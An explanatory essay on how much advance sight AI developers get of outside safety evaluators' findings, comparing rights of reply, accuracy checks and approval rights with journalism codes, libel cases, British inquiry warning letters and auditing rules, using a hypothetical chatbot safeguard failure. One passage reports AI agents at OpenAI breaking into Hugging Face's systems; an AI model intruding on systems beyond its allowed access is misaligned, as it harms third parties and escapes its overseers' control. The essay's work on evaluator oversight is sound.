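# Giving audited AI developers early sight of external safety findings

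## Who reports on AI developers, and what a developer may see first

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable AI systems and run their own safety tests on them. Outside testers include nonprofit research groups, government institutes, university researchers, security specialists and, occasionally, newspapers. Many of them show the company some of their findings before publishing them. Advance access is the general term for any sight of findings that the company gets before the public does.

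The term covers very different arrangements. One company learns by email that a report will come out on Thursday, while another gets the full draft, three weeks to read it and the power to block its publication. How much a company can ask for depends a lot on how the report came about.

An evaluator is an outside person or organisation that tests or investigates an AI developer and reports the result. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do on their own. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and SecureBio works on biological risks. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments. The audited party is the company being examined, whether or not it agreed.

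"Audited" is a loose word there, and "audit" itself has a stricter meaning. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "assessment" for any work that measures a system or checks a claim about it. An audit, for them, is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so as to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. They wrote in January 2026 that auditing of frontier developers, with the deep access to non-public information that they have in mind, did not yet exist, although they counted one METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at their lowest level of assurance. (Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, so they have a stake in the answer.)

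### Three kinds of report

A commissioned report is one that the developer asks for and usually pays for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that a company may want an outsider to confirm the company's own tests, to study the same question with different methods, or to supply expertise that the company lacks. The Forum's list of what makes such work effective includes independence of judgment and confidentiality agreements, but not a right to publish.

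An access report starts from the evaluator's own question but requires something that only the developer can provide, such as an unreleased model, a version without the usual safety training, internal logs, or staff to interview. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked inside OpenAI to find out how the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People who work inside a developer in this way, with access to its internal systems and staff, are called embedded evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the investigation as one of the first two of its type.

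An uninvited report is one that the developer never agreed to. Its author works from a product anyone can buy, public documents, employees' accounts, or leaked papers. Examples include newspaper investigations and public scorecards such as the AI Safety Index, which grade companies mostly on what they have published. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators have only the access of an ordinary user, so a lot of outside testing doesn't need the developer's agreement.

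These categories can overlap. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers payment to all of its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that no payment depends on the result. An evaluator that accepts payment but chooses its own methods falls somewhere between commission and access. Legal requirements can also make the categories less distinct. Illinois' SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, requires large developers to retain an outside auditor every year, so a developer still hires the auditor but cannot choose to go without one.

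Who is reporting matters because a developer can demand a say in the report only if it has something to withhold, such as payment or access. A developer that pays for the work can write review rights into the contract. One that grants access can attach conditions, and evaluators have few other ways to test an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues report that these contracts are almost always confidential and individually negotiated, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of work that uses non-public information.

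Under Anthropic's arrangements in late 2026, evaluators who did narrow reviews needed the company's permission to publish, while those with more access did not, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Whether an evaluator needs permission seems to depend as much on trust and reputation as on how much information is shared.

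A developer that did not invite a report has no contract entitling it to see the findings early. Apart from defamation and trade-secret law, what it sees depends on the author's professional standards. The developer may still have leverage, because researchers usually test a model through an ordinary account, under terms of service that the company wrote and can enforce. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that people who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise in advance not to retaliate against good-faith testing, as software companies often do for people who report security flaws. Without such a promise, a researcher may share a draft out of fear, and outsiders can't tell whether the reason was fear or courtesy.

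### From raw result to publication

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tests a safeguard meant to stop a chatbot from helping with a dangerous task. The chatbot helps anyway in 18 of 60 trials, a failure rate of 30%.

That raw result already involves some judgment, since somebody had to read 60 transcripts and decide what counted as help. Sixty trials is also a small sample. If the trials were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 20% to 43%, so an evaluator who writes without qualification that the safeguard fails three times in ten overstates the precision of the result.

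The evaluator then privately tells the developer that it has tested the safeguard and intends to publish, and it may describe the failures at the same time. Next, it writes a draft that presents the count of failures along with claims about how the trials worked, why the failures matter and what the developer ought to do. The developer comments on the draft, and the evaluator revises it or explains why it will not. The evaluator then releases the report, sometimes after an embargo, which is an agreement not to publish or discuss the report before a set time. After the release, the developer publishes a correction, makes a repair, rebuts the report or stays silent.

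Real cases don't always include every step. A journalist often sends questions without ever sharing a draft, and a security researcher may notify the developer months before writing anything for the public.

A developer can do the most good and the most damage during comments and revision, because readers normally see only the final text. In the OpenAI investigation, the drafting process seems to have helped the evaluators get more evidence. They had planned two days on site, but earlier versions of their report had limitations and open questions, and OpenAI agreed to two further visits so they could work on these, bringing the total to six days. They still could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

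Charnock and colleagues would also give the developer less choice about whether to respond publicly. They recommend that it publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it will adopt and how, and then report its progress periodically.

### Six rights

"The company saw it first" can mean any of six things, five of which can be ranked by how much control the company has over the text, from none to complete.

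Notice is the weakest form of early sight. The developer learns that a report is coming, roughly what it concerns, and perhaps the date. In the hypothetical case, it would know that someone had tested the safeguard but might not know the figure.

The right of reply entitles the subject of a report to answer allegations before publication, but not to see or change the text. For example, an evaluator tells the developer that 18 of 60 trials failed, asks for its response, and reports that response.

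In an accuracy check, the developer reads the draft, or its factual parts, and may point out errors. The author decides what to change. If the developer says the evaluator tested an outdated version of the safeguard, for example, the evaluator must look into the claim but does not have to agree.

In a confidentiality review, the developer can ask for redactions, which are removals of protected or dangerous information, such as the exact wording that got past the safeguard. How much it can ask to remove depends largely on how the agreement defines "protected". Charnock and colleagues recommend defining the term narrowly, keeping the evaluator in charge of the text, and letting the evaluator publish a redaction statement on whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions.

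The strongest right is the approval right, a contractual power to decide whether a report or a passage may be published at all. The sample contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 contained one. An approval right in effect includes the weaker rights, because a company that can refuse the whole report can bargain over any sentence in it.

Time to repair is separate from the ladder because it affects when a report is published, not what it says. The idea comes from software security, where coordinated disclosure combines private notice of a flaw with publication after a fix or an agreed deadline. The deadline is essential because a developer that is allowed to delay a report until it finishes the repair, however long that takes, has something close to an approval right.

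| Right | What the audited party sees | What it can change | What it can delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | That a report is coming, and its subject | Nothing | Nothing |
| Right of reply | The allegations, without the text | Nothing in the findings; it adds its answer | Publication, for a short answering period |
| Accuracy check | The draft or its factual parts | Nothing directly; the author decides on corrections | Publication, for a set review period |
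| Confidentiality review | The draft or its sensitive parts | Specific protected or dangerous details | Publication, until both sides settle the redactions |
| Approval right | The full text | Anything, by refusing consent | Publication, without limit |
| Time to repair | The flaw, and how to reproduce it | Nothing | Publication, until a fix or the deadline |

The lower rights of notice, reply and an accuracy check need no contract. An author can offer them as a professional courtesy and withdraw them if the company abuses them. A company has an approval right only if an evaluator has granted it by contract. For audits, Brundage and colleagues would give companies fixed points at which to correct facts, add context and answer preliminary conclusions. They also want a record of those responses, so that readers can see what the company objected to and what the auditor did about it.

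### Two aims that conflict

A report on an AI developer should be correct and fair to the company, and readers should be able to trust that the company did not shape it. Giving the company advance access helps make the report correct and fair but puts that trust at risk, and the risk grows with each higher level of access.

An outside tester often cannot be sure which version of an AI system it tested, or whether the system was working properly, and this strengthens the case for showing the developer something. Brundage and colleagues list several practical problems: companies update a model in the middle of an evaluation, substitute a weaker version without notice when their servers are busy, or run an interface with bugs that appear only after hours of testing. If the chatbot's developer had changed the model after trial 40, the 30% would be an average over two different systems. The evaluator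 might never find out about the change, but the developer could check for it in its own records.

But the developer also has a financial and reputational stake in the result. Evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, so one that hopes for an invitation next year can soften a finding without being asked. A report is therefore not necessarily independent just because the developer had no right to approve it, though such a right is a good reason to doubt its independence.

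The two aims came into public conflict in October 2026. Anthropic's chief executive had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* then reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said that it did not want the right to approve full texts and that it routinely redacted confidential information.

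The worry about secrets is at least partly genuine, because some details of how a company trains and protects its models would help rivals and attackers. But another of Reuters' sources said that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge the risk. No definition of "confidential" will remove that overlap.

Outsiders who do not know the terms of a safety test can mistake it for an audit, as some did with METR's early work. METR's team, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024), Beth Barnes of METR described this work as informal pilots, or research collaborations, under non-disclosure agreements, and said METR had audited neither model. METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what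 it found, she wrote, and nobody had formally agreed that its results would affect whether the companies released the models.

The team also lacked the access that a proper evaluation requires. OpenAI acknowledged in its account of the GPT-4 tests that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) and never had the version that the company released. That version had improvements relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier ones.

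Two years later, METR's position had changed a great deal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors that November, including METR, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. "METR tested the model" would have been true of both GPT-4 in 2023 and a new Claude model in 2026, but readers could not have known from that sentence that METR needed OpenAI's consent to publish a bad result about GPT-4.

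## The right to answer allegations before they are published

A reporter who has found something damaging about a company usually offers it a right of reply by letter. The letter lists the allegations and sets a deadline for an answer, but the reporter does not normally send the article.

Sending the company a list of allegations, rather than the draft, shows it only what it has to answer. A draft would also show it the headline, the order of the argument, the quotations from critics and the places where the evidence is thin, and would invite comments on all of them. Under the BBC's *Guidance* on the right of reply, programme makers do not normally have to volunteer even the fact that they filmed someone secretly. If the subject asks questions, they should normally answer honestly and as openly as fairness demands, though they may have to balance this against protecting a source.

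### What an adequate request contains

In the invented case of the chatbot whose safeguard failed in 18 of 60 trials, the evaluator might write this to the developer:

> Between 3 and 7 August we tested the safeguard that should stop your chatbot from helping with a dangerous task. We used an ordinary paid account, and the interface showed the same version number throughout. In 18 of 60 trials, the chatbot gave help that both of our readers judged usable. We intend to report this figure with its margin of error and say that it contradicts your public claim that the model "reliably refuses" such requests. Do you dispute the count or the way we ran the trials? Did the model or the safeguard change during those five days? Did your own tests find this failure before release? Please reply by noon on 24 August. We will print a fair summary of your answer beside the finding, or report that you gave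 none.

The dates and account type let the developer's engineers look for the sessions in their records, and the count gives them a specific figure to dispute. The sentence about the public claim probably matters most, and a hurried author could easily leave it out. Without it, the company would know only that someone had tested its safeguard, and could not guess that the report will also accuse it of misleading customers.

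An evaluator could write to a developer, "We are preparing a report on the safety of your chatbot and would welcome a comment by five o'clock." This message appears to offer a right of reply, but the developer can't answer the allegations because the message doesn't state them.

Suppose the developer answers that it replaced the model after trial 40. The evaluator checks its transcripts and finds 16 failures in the first 40 trials and 2 in the last 20. The overall failure rate of 30% now looks more like 40% for the old model and 10% for the new one. This split doesn't prove the developer's account, so the evaluator would still want a record of the change. The developer has also had to admit that the old model failed more often than the evaluator thought.

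### What the journalism codes require

Journalists' codes treat such a letter as normal practice. Under rule 7.11 of the UK regulator's Broadcasting Code (Ofcom, 2017), if a programme alleges wrongdoing or incompetence or makes another significant allegation, the broadcaster should normally give those concerned "an appropriate and timely opportunity to respond".

The equivalent principle in *Section 6* of the BBC's Editorial Guidelines, on fairness, also covers "a strong and damaging critique" of an identifiable person or organisation. Programme makers may go ahead without a reply if they have an editorial justification. A shorter provision in the code of the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, calls on journalists to "diligently seek subjects of news coverage" so that those subjects can respond to criticism or allegations of wrongdoing.

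None of these provisions mentions a draft, and none gives the subject any say over publication. They differ in how hard the journalist has to try to reach the subject. One unanswered email to a press office might count as an "opportunity", but probably not as diligent seeking. Ofcom can also penalise a broadcaster that breaks its code, while the American code is voluntary.

These codes don't bind AI evaluators, who are not broadcasters and usually not journalists, but they are still a reasonable model. The claim about the chatbot's safeguard is a significant allegation on any ordinary reading. Both British texts protect organisations as well as individuals, so a developer of any size would qualify.

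The codes are vague about how long to allow for a response, probably on purpose. The BBC's guidance sets no fixed period, and the fair amount of time depends on circumstances such as the nature and complexity of the allegations. A yes-or-no question about a press release might need a day. The questions in the invented letter would need longer, because someone would have to search records from August.

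The author also has to take the answer into account. Under Ofcom's rule 7.9, makers of factual programmes should take reasonable care not to omit or disregard material facts in a way that is unfair to a person or organisation. Channel 4, a British broadcaster, says in its compliance guidance that inaccurate content will probably be unfair to somebody too. An evaluator that asked whether the model had changed, learned that it had and still printed the 30% average would defeat the purpose of asking.

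### Reynolds: asking for comment as part of responsible journalism

The outcome of a British court case depended partly on a newspaper's failure to ask for comment. The Sunday Times had accused Albert Reynolds, a former Irish prime minister, of misleading his parliament. The House of Lords heard that the newspaper had not asked Reynolds for his side and had left out the defence he gave in parliament, according to The Irish Times' *Appeal told Reynolds not asked for comment*.

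Reynolds sued for libel. The newspaper claimed qualified privilege, a defence that can protect a publisher even when it cannot prove its statement true, and argued that the defence should cover all political information. In *Reynolds v Times Newspapers Ltd* (1999), the House of Lords rejected that argument. The Independent's *Law Report* records that the judges also denied the newspaper the defence on the facts of the case, by three to two.

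After the case, judges would assess a publisher's conduct using ten factors, which PastPaperHero's study guide to the case summarises. They include the seriousness of the allegation, the steps taken to verify it, the urgency of the matter and whether the publisher sought comment from the claimant. A publisher that had behaved responsibly on a matter of public interest could have a defence even if its story was wrong.

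Courts therefore weighed whether a publisher had sought comment, but one that had not could still win. Swan Turton's *Reynolds defence is reviewed by the House of Lords* quotes a judge in a later case, *Jameel v Wall Street Journal Europe*, who thought that fairness may require an opportunity to comment if practicable, and that the weight of this will vary from case to case. Parliament later replaced the Reynolds defence with a statutory one in the Defamation Act 2013, which depends on whether the publisher reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest. A publisher that never asked for the other side will presumably find that harder to show.

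This gives an uninvited evaluator a selfish reason to write the letter. If a developer sues for libel over the safeguard report, an evaluator that asked precise questions and printed the answers is in a much better position than one that didn't. The codes also support sending the letter, but their purpose is to protect the developer.

### Mosley: why the court did not make notice compulsory

If asking for a response before publication is good practice, a legislature might require it. Max Mosley, then head of world motor racing's governing body, sought a similar legal duty at the European Court of Human Rights after a British newspaper published details of his sex life without warning him. He had won damages in England, but he argued that money could not restore his privacy and that only advance notice would have let him ask a judge to stop the story. He claimed that the United Kingdom had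 breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, by not requiring newspapers to notify people before publishing such stories.

He lost, and the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Mosley v. the United Kingdom* (2011) sets out the practical problems with such a law. It would need an exception for stories in the public interest, because otherwise a corrupt minister would be entitled to a warning. But a newspaper could then decide that its own story qualified and publish without notice. 5RB's *Mosley v UK*, a barristers' case note, adds that the court was concerned that the exception's uncertain limits could have a chilling effect. A reporter who cannot tell in advance whether a judge will accept her reason for not giving notice may drop a story she was entitled to publish.

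*Max Mosley loses prior notification bid in European Court* quotes the court's view that a duty to notify people before publication would "only be as strong as the sanctions imposed for failing to observe it". An ordinary fine would be unlikely to deter a newspaper with a profitable scoop. Criminal penalties or punitive fines might deter it, but they would also threaten political reporters and investigative journalists whose work had nothing to do with anyone's sex life. Strasbourg Observers (2011), an academic blog, notes that the judges saw a particular need to look beyond Mosley's case to the effect on the press generally. They gave the United Kingdom wide discretion and concluded that Article 8 does not require a legally binding duty of notice.

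The ruling concerns legal compulsion and does not change the professional duty to seek comment. Mosley also wanted notice for a different reason than most subjects of a safety report would. He wanted to prevent publication, because no reply could have made the details private again, whereas a developer can answer a claim about a failure rate. The court had no doubt that the newspaper stayed silent at least mainly to avoid an injunction. Attempts to stop publication are a separate problem with advance notice.

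But the court's dilemma over penalties would also apply to AI evaluations. If a government fined evaluators for failing to warn developers, a small fine would change little, and a large one could deter a nonprofit with a dozen staff from publishing at all. The case for sending developers a letter before publication is therefore stronger as a professional norm than as a law.

### Warning letters in British public inquiries

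British public inquiries have much more experience than AI evaluators in giving advance notice of criticism, and their process is more formal. The practice began with a royal commission under Lord Justice Salmon, which reported in 1966. Inquiries sent "Salmon letters" to warn witnesses of likely criticisms and give them a chance to respond. Critics thought the Salmon procedures suited a trial between opponents better than an inquiry, as an MP complained in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 17th November 2016* (2016).

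The practice is now usually called Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell. Government inspectors had found him unfit to run a public company, and he went to court over how they had treated him. Lewis Silkin's *The regulator and the right of reply* traces the name to two cases, *Re Pergamon Press* and *Maxwell v Department of Trade and Industry*. Maxwell lost, but according to a minister speaking in the Commons (Parallel Parliament, *Maxwellisation Process Debate*, 2016), the Court of Appeal reaffirmed that natural justice requires giving people notice of actual or potential criticism so that they can respond.

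Parliament then passed the Inquiries Act 2005, and the Inquiry Rules 2006 followed. According to Fieldfisher's *The risk of criticising third parties in decisions*, rule 13 turned the Salmon letters into a formal system of warning letters for inquiries under the Act. Other inquiries, including the one into the Iraq war, used similar practices even though the rules did not apply to them.

These letters vary in how much they reveal. The Robert Hamill Inquiry's *Maxwell Letters* describes a letter that gives only the gist of a proposed criticism and goes only to people who have had no earlier fair chance to deal with it. The Iraq Inquiry gave its witnesses more than a reporter's letter would, sending them the critical passages of the draft and the supporting evidence, but not the full draft or even every reference to them.

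The duty can also extend to people who were not under investigation. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, planned to publish its reasons for penalising auditors at PwC. Taveta, a company connected with the audit, objected that the document criticised it and its managers without a hearing. According to Lewis Silkin's account, a judge found it arguable that the regulator owed them fairness, because the duty arose from public law once a body decided to publish criticism.

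On that reasoning, a government evaluator such as the UK AI Security Institute might well owe a public-law duty to an engineer it named in a report about her employer. A private nonprofit like METR would not, though the engineer's interest would be just as great.

### How much delay the letters caused

Warning letters have a reputation for causing delay, largely because of the Iraq Inquiry. Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced the inquiry in June 2009 and expected it to take a year. Its chairman, Sir John Chilcot, published the report in July 2016. Patterson recounts in *Chilcot delays* that Chilcot had before then named Maxwellisation as a major cause of the delay.

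The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons still to be learned from the Chilcot Inquiry* (2017) sets out much of the inquiry's timeline. The hearings finished in 2011, and the first extracts of the draft went to witnesses in October 2014. Even if the letters to witnesses accounted for all the time from then until publication, that would be 21 of the inquiry's 85 or so months, about a quarter. The true share must be smaller, since the inquiry also had to finish, edit and produce a very long text in that time.

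Chilcot had hoped to begin sending the letters a year earlier, in October 2013. He told MPs in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015) that he would not send even provisional criticisms until he knew what supporting evidence the government would let him publish. The hardest argument was over communications between Tony Blair and George W. Bush. Officials agreed the principles in May 2014 and the details only at the end of September. The dispute about confidentiality therefore held up the letters for a year, and the letters got much of the blame for the delay. Sir Jeremy Heywood later attributed the inquiry's length to its scope and gave no weight to declassification, but he was the senior official who had negotiated the releases, so he was hardly neutral.

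In February 2015 Chilcot confirmed that the letters were the only reason he could not publish that March. He also said he had no evidence that anyone was stalling. That was weak reassurance four months into the process, though the final report did describe the recipients as constructive. But the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee records that Chilcot later told MPs the replies had alerted his team to relevant documents it had never seen, even though the inquiry had already gone through more than 150,000 government documents.

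Secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge the process while it was going on. Jack Straw, foreign secretary during the invasion, told the Commons that all relevant witnesses had to sign confidentiality undertakings (Parallel Parliament, *Iraq Inquiry Debate*, 2015). Chilcot would not even disclose how many people had received letters.

The best broader evidence comes from the barrister Andrew Green, whom the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked in 2016 to review the practice. The committee was concerned that a report by two financial regulators on the collapse of the bank HBOS had spent about 14 months in Maxwellisation. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Green and his co-author Fraser Campbell said that 12 of the 13 report authors who gave them evidence had used such a process, and that ten of those 12 found it generally helpful. Of the ten financial reports they examined,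 only the one on HBOS had a very significant and disproportionate delay.

Allen & Overy's *Maxwellisation* reports that the HBOS review received 1,425 representations from 35 people and their lawyers, or about 41 per person. Review staff analysed every one and passed the contentious ones to a joint committee of the two regulators. Some representations led the regulators to criticise new people or strengthen existing criticisms, which required a second round.

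Green suspected that the trouble had started much earlier, because the regulators had shown witnesses few of the underlying documents during the investigation. People who first read a criticism at the end will naturally ask what it is based on, and the regulators eventually released 71 documents to them. However, Green had not audited the HBOS process, and when an MP pressed him on how long it should have taken, he could say only that it could have been "somewhat" quicker.

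Green's central legal conclusion was that critics must give people a fair opportunity to respond before publication, but need not offer another at the end to those who have already had one. He thought it was a mistake to promise everyone a full final round at the outset. In six financial reports, recipients had between one and three weeks to answer, and he thought 21 days was usually enough. The law firm Ashurst objected that a strict timetable could be unfair, and Green accepted that some cases need longer.

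He also found little evidence that lawyers used the process to water down criticism. That result deserves less confidence than the figures on delay, because few authors will admit that a lawyer talked them out of a sound finding.

The rigid statutory version looks harder to defend. Robert Francis, who led the inquiry into failures of care at Mid Staffordshire hospitals, told Green's team that the rules had added about six months to it. Sir Brian Leveson, who ran the inquiry into press conduct, said that following rule 13 to the letter "would have killed any prospect" of finishing on time, according to *When Things Go Wrong*, a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE. Green recommended that the government revoke rules 13 to 15 and let inquiry chairs follow the common law, which is more flexible.

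An AI evaluator can use the simpler version of this process. If it works inside a developer and raises each adverse finding with the engineers as it arises, it may have little left to ask at the end. An outsider who tested through an ordinary account hasn't given the company a chance to respond, so it owes the company one letter setting out its findings, with a deadline for reply. Neither evaluator needs to promise a second chance to respond, though a new and more serious allegation would call for a new letter.

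### The fairness argument, premise by premise

The case for asking first, whether a reporter or an inquiry makes it, comes down to something like this:

1. Publication can cause serious harm to the person or organisation that it criticises.
2. The author may lack evidence that the subject has.
3. A later correction does not undo the harm.
4. So the author should give the subject a fair chance to answer before publication.

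The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that asking for a response does fairly little harm. That is probably true if the safeguard report is delayed by three weeks. It would not be true if the delay were fourteen months, or if people kept getting dangerous help from the chatbot in the meantime.

Under Green's test, a criticism is serious enough to require a response if it may adversely affect someone's interests, including their career or reputation. A bad safety report about a large AI company easily meets this test, since it could drive away customers or bring in a regulator. But the company can absorb a lot of harm because it has lawyers, a press office and other products to sell.

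Suppose the safeguard report instead names the engineer who approved the release. She may have only one career, in a small field, and anyone who searches for her name will find the accusation for years. An accurate report of a bad failure is supposed to have consequences, so a report is unfair only if it causes harm that the evidence doesn't justify.

**Missing evidence.** The premise that those criticised may hold evidence the investigators lack is strongest for the company, whose records can settle questions about the model and the safeguard that an outsider can only guess at. The Iraq Inquiry also supports it, because the investigators had extraordinary access to documents and still learned of new ones from the people they criticised.

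The engineer may know that she objected to the release, or that a manager overruled her. But she may not be able to prove it, because the emails belong to her employer and she may have signed a confidentiality agreement. Like the HBOS witnesses, she might need to see some of the evidence before she can answer it.

The premise that correction comes too late is only partly true for a large company. Such a company can publish a rebuttal within the hour and expect newspapers to quote it, so a good answer will usually be heard. Still, some customers will see the accusation and miss the answer, and the company may not recover a contract it loses in the first week.

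The engineer has no comparable audience. A disclaimer that the report makes no finding against her may not protect her either. In the Taveta case the regulator offered such a disclaimer, and Mondaq's *Misinformation and Maxwellisation* reports that the judge did not accept that a disclaimer would satisfy the duty of fairness in every case.

For a named employee, all three premises hold, and the argument is about ordinary fairness. For a large company, the argument rests mostly on the second premise, and the company's answer mainly benefits readers, who get a more accurate report. Campbell made a similar point to the Treasury Committee when he said that accuracy is a public interest as well as a private one. The need for accuracy is a good reason to ask the company precise questions, but a much weaker reason to delay a finding that the company dislikes but cannot dispute.

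The company also cannot answer on the engineer's behalf. Its easiest defence may be that one employee made a mistake, which is the claim she would want to contest. An evaluator that plans to name her should write to her separately and ask the company to release her from any confidentiality agreement that would stop her from replying.

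## Checking a draft for factual errors

A letter of allegations covers only the points that its author already expects the company to dispute. In the invented case, the evaluator would ask the developer about the 18 failures, but not whether the methods paragraph names the right version of the chatbot, because it has no reason to doubt that. Someone who knows the system has to read the draft to catch that sort of mistake.

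In an accuracy check, the audited company points out factual errors in the draft, and the author decides which corrections to accept. If the author had to accept them all, the company would be close to having a right to approve the report.

An evaluator that collects a company's comments also has an obligation to consider them. If it ignores them, the report gains only a note that the company saw the draft. Government auditors and health inspectors have written rules on handling comments, and these require more of a report's author than the journalism codes do.

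### How auditors and inspectors handle comments

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sets rules for government auditors in its *Government Auditing Standards* (2024). Under GAO's *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials*, auditors ask the officials in charge of the audited body for their views on the findings, conclusions and recommendations. They print or summarise any written comments. If the officials comment only orally, the auditors send them a written summary to check for accuracy.

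When the comments contradict the draft, the auditors must assess whether they are valid. If a comment is valid and supported by enough evidence, the auditors change the report. Otherwise, they explain in the report why they disagree. If a body refuses to comment, or cannot do so within a reasonable time, the auditors may issue the report without its comments and should tell readers that it gave none.

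GAO treats small corrections differently. It defines "technical comments" as those that address points of fact or are editorial, and that do not concern the methodology, findings, conclusions or recommendations. Auditors may disclose that they received technical comments, but GAO does not require them to. This is sensible for a misspelt name, but in a report on an AI system, changing one figure can matter more than a page of argument. Readers may see an agency's whole argument about a finding and never learn which figure the agency got changed.

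The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects hospitals, care homes and doctors' surgeries in England, and inspection is compulsory for most of them. Under CQC's *How to submit factual accuracy comments*, a provider has ten working days to review the draft report. The provider can correct typographical and numerical errors, challenge inaccurate information that contributed to a judgement, and supply information the inspectors left out. It must support any factual challenge with evidence that relates to the time of the assessment.

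A provider may not use the check to dispute a rating just because it disagrees with it, or to complain about how the inspectors worked, which CQC handles through a separate complaints procedure. CQC will release extracts from an inspector's notes if the provider needs them to understand the basis for a statement, but it will not release the full notes or identify anyone who reported a concern in confidence.

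Providers have not always kept within these limits. Some used CQC's old form, which had a single box for all comments, to criticise inspectors, according to *Improved Factual Accuracy Comments Process* (2017), an opinion from RPC, the committee that checks the British government's estimates of what regulation costs business. In August 2016 CQC replaced the form with one that had separate boxes for typographical and numerical errors, the accuracy of the evidence and its completeness. An AI evaluator could easily do the same. A developer that had to choose a box for each comment would find it harder to present an argument about tone as a correction.

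The person who wrote the draft also has a reason to reject corrections, since accepting one means admitting a mistake. According to CQC's *How we'll respond*, a staff member who is independent of the original assessment therefore reviews all responses. A small nonprofit may not have a separate department for this, but it could ask a colleague who did not run the tests to review them.

Two financial bodies draw the boundaries in other ways. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes staff reports on its members' economies, and a government sees the report on its own country before release. The IMF's transparency policy has separate rules for corrections and deletions. A government may ask for a correction if the report contains a factual error or misstates the government's own views, for example. It may ask for a deletion if a passage, such as a view on the exchange rate, is highly market-sensitive.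 Political embarrassment is not a ground for either. (Governments can usually refuse publication altogether, so these limits protect readers less than they seem to.)

Keeping requests to correct errors separate from requests about sensitive material stops a government from calling a sentence inaccurate when it really objects to the sentence being sensitive. A developer could easily mix the two in its comments on a safety report. To claim that a paragraph misdescribes its filter, the developer needs evidence about the filter. If it objects that the paragraph would help someone get past the filter, it needs an argument about harm, and the paragraph may still be accurate.

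Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, allows a share analyst at one of these firms to send a company sections of a draft so that it can verify facts. The sections must not include the research summary, the analyst's rating of the shares or the target price. If the analyst then wants to change the rating or the target, the brokerage's legal or compliance staff must first approve the change in writing.

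A company that doesn't know its rating can't work backwards from it to find which facts would have to change to improve it. An AI evaluator could likewise send the developer its methods and results but withhold its overall assessment. But then the developer can't point out if the assessment doesn't follow from the results. To address this, the evaluator can put its main criticisms in a letter to the developer, as a journalist would.

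### Telling a fact from a judgement

Each of these procedures depends on separating facts, such as the number of trials, from judgements, such as whether the company is trustworthy. But many disputes involve both.

Suppose the draft says the evaluator tested version 4.2 of the chatbot, but the developer's records show that the account was running version 4.1. The version is a matter of fact, and the developer is in the best position to know it. The evaluator should ask for the records and correct the number.

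The developer may also say that the whole finding should be removed because it concerns the wrong model. Whether to remove it is a judgement that depends on who was using version 4.1. If most customers were, the finding matters as much as before. If only a handful of old accounts still had it, the evaluator should probably rerun the tests on the version everyone else uses.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, recommends that evaluators report the model version and any settings that could affect the result. These include the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and the system prompt, which gives the model its standing instructions. If evaluators list these in the draft, the developer's engineers have specific details to check.

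The developer might also argue that several of the 18 failures weren't failures, because the chatbot only repeated what anyone could read in a library book. Part of this is factual. If the evaluator counts an answer as a failure only when it contains a usable instruction, two people can reread the transcript of trial 23 and look for one. But whether freely available instructions should count is a question of method, and GAO does not treat objections to method as technical comments. The evaluator can keep its own definition and report both counts, with 18 failures under its definition and, say, 11 under the developer's.

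Applying a fixed criterion also takes judgement. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by university researchers, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that two team members, who had helped to design the project, separately scored each company on every question. They disagreed on 138 of 1,300 scores, or more than one in ten, and settled each disagreement by discussion. A company that disputes a tenth of its scores may therefore be doing so in good faith.

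Automated marking raises a similar problem. Many evaluators use a second AI model to decide whether each answer counts as a refusal, and ISED warns that such a marker can make mistakes that consistently push the result in one direction. If the developer shows that the marker recorded a failure whenever the chatbot explained its refusal, the developer has found a factual error, even though the complaint seems to be about method.

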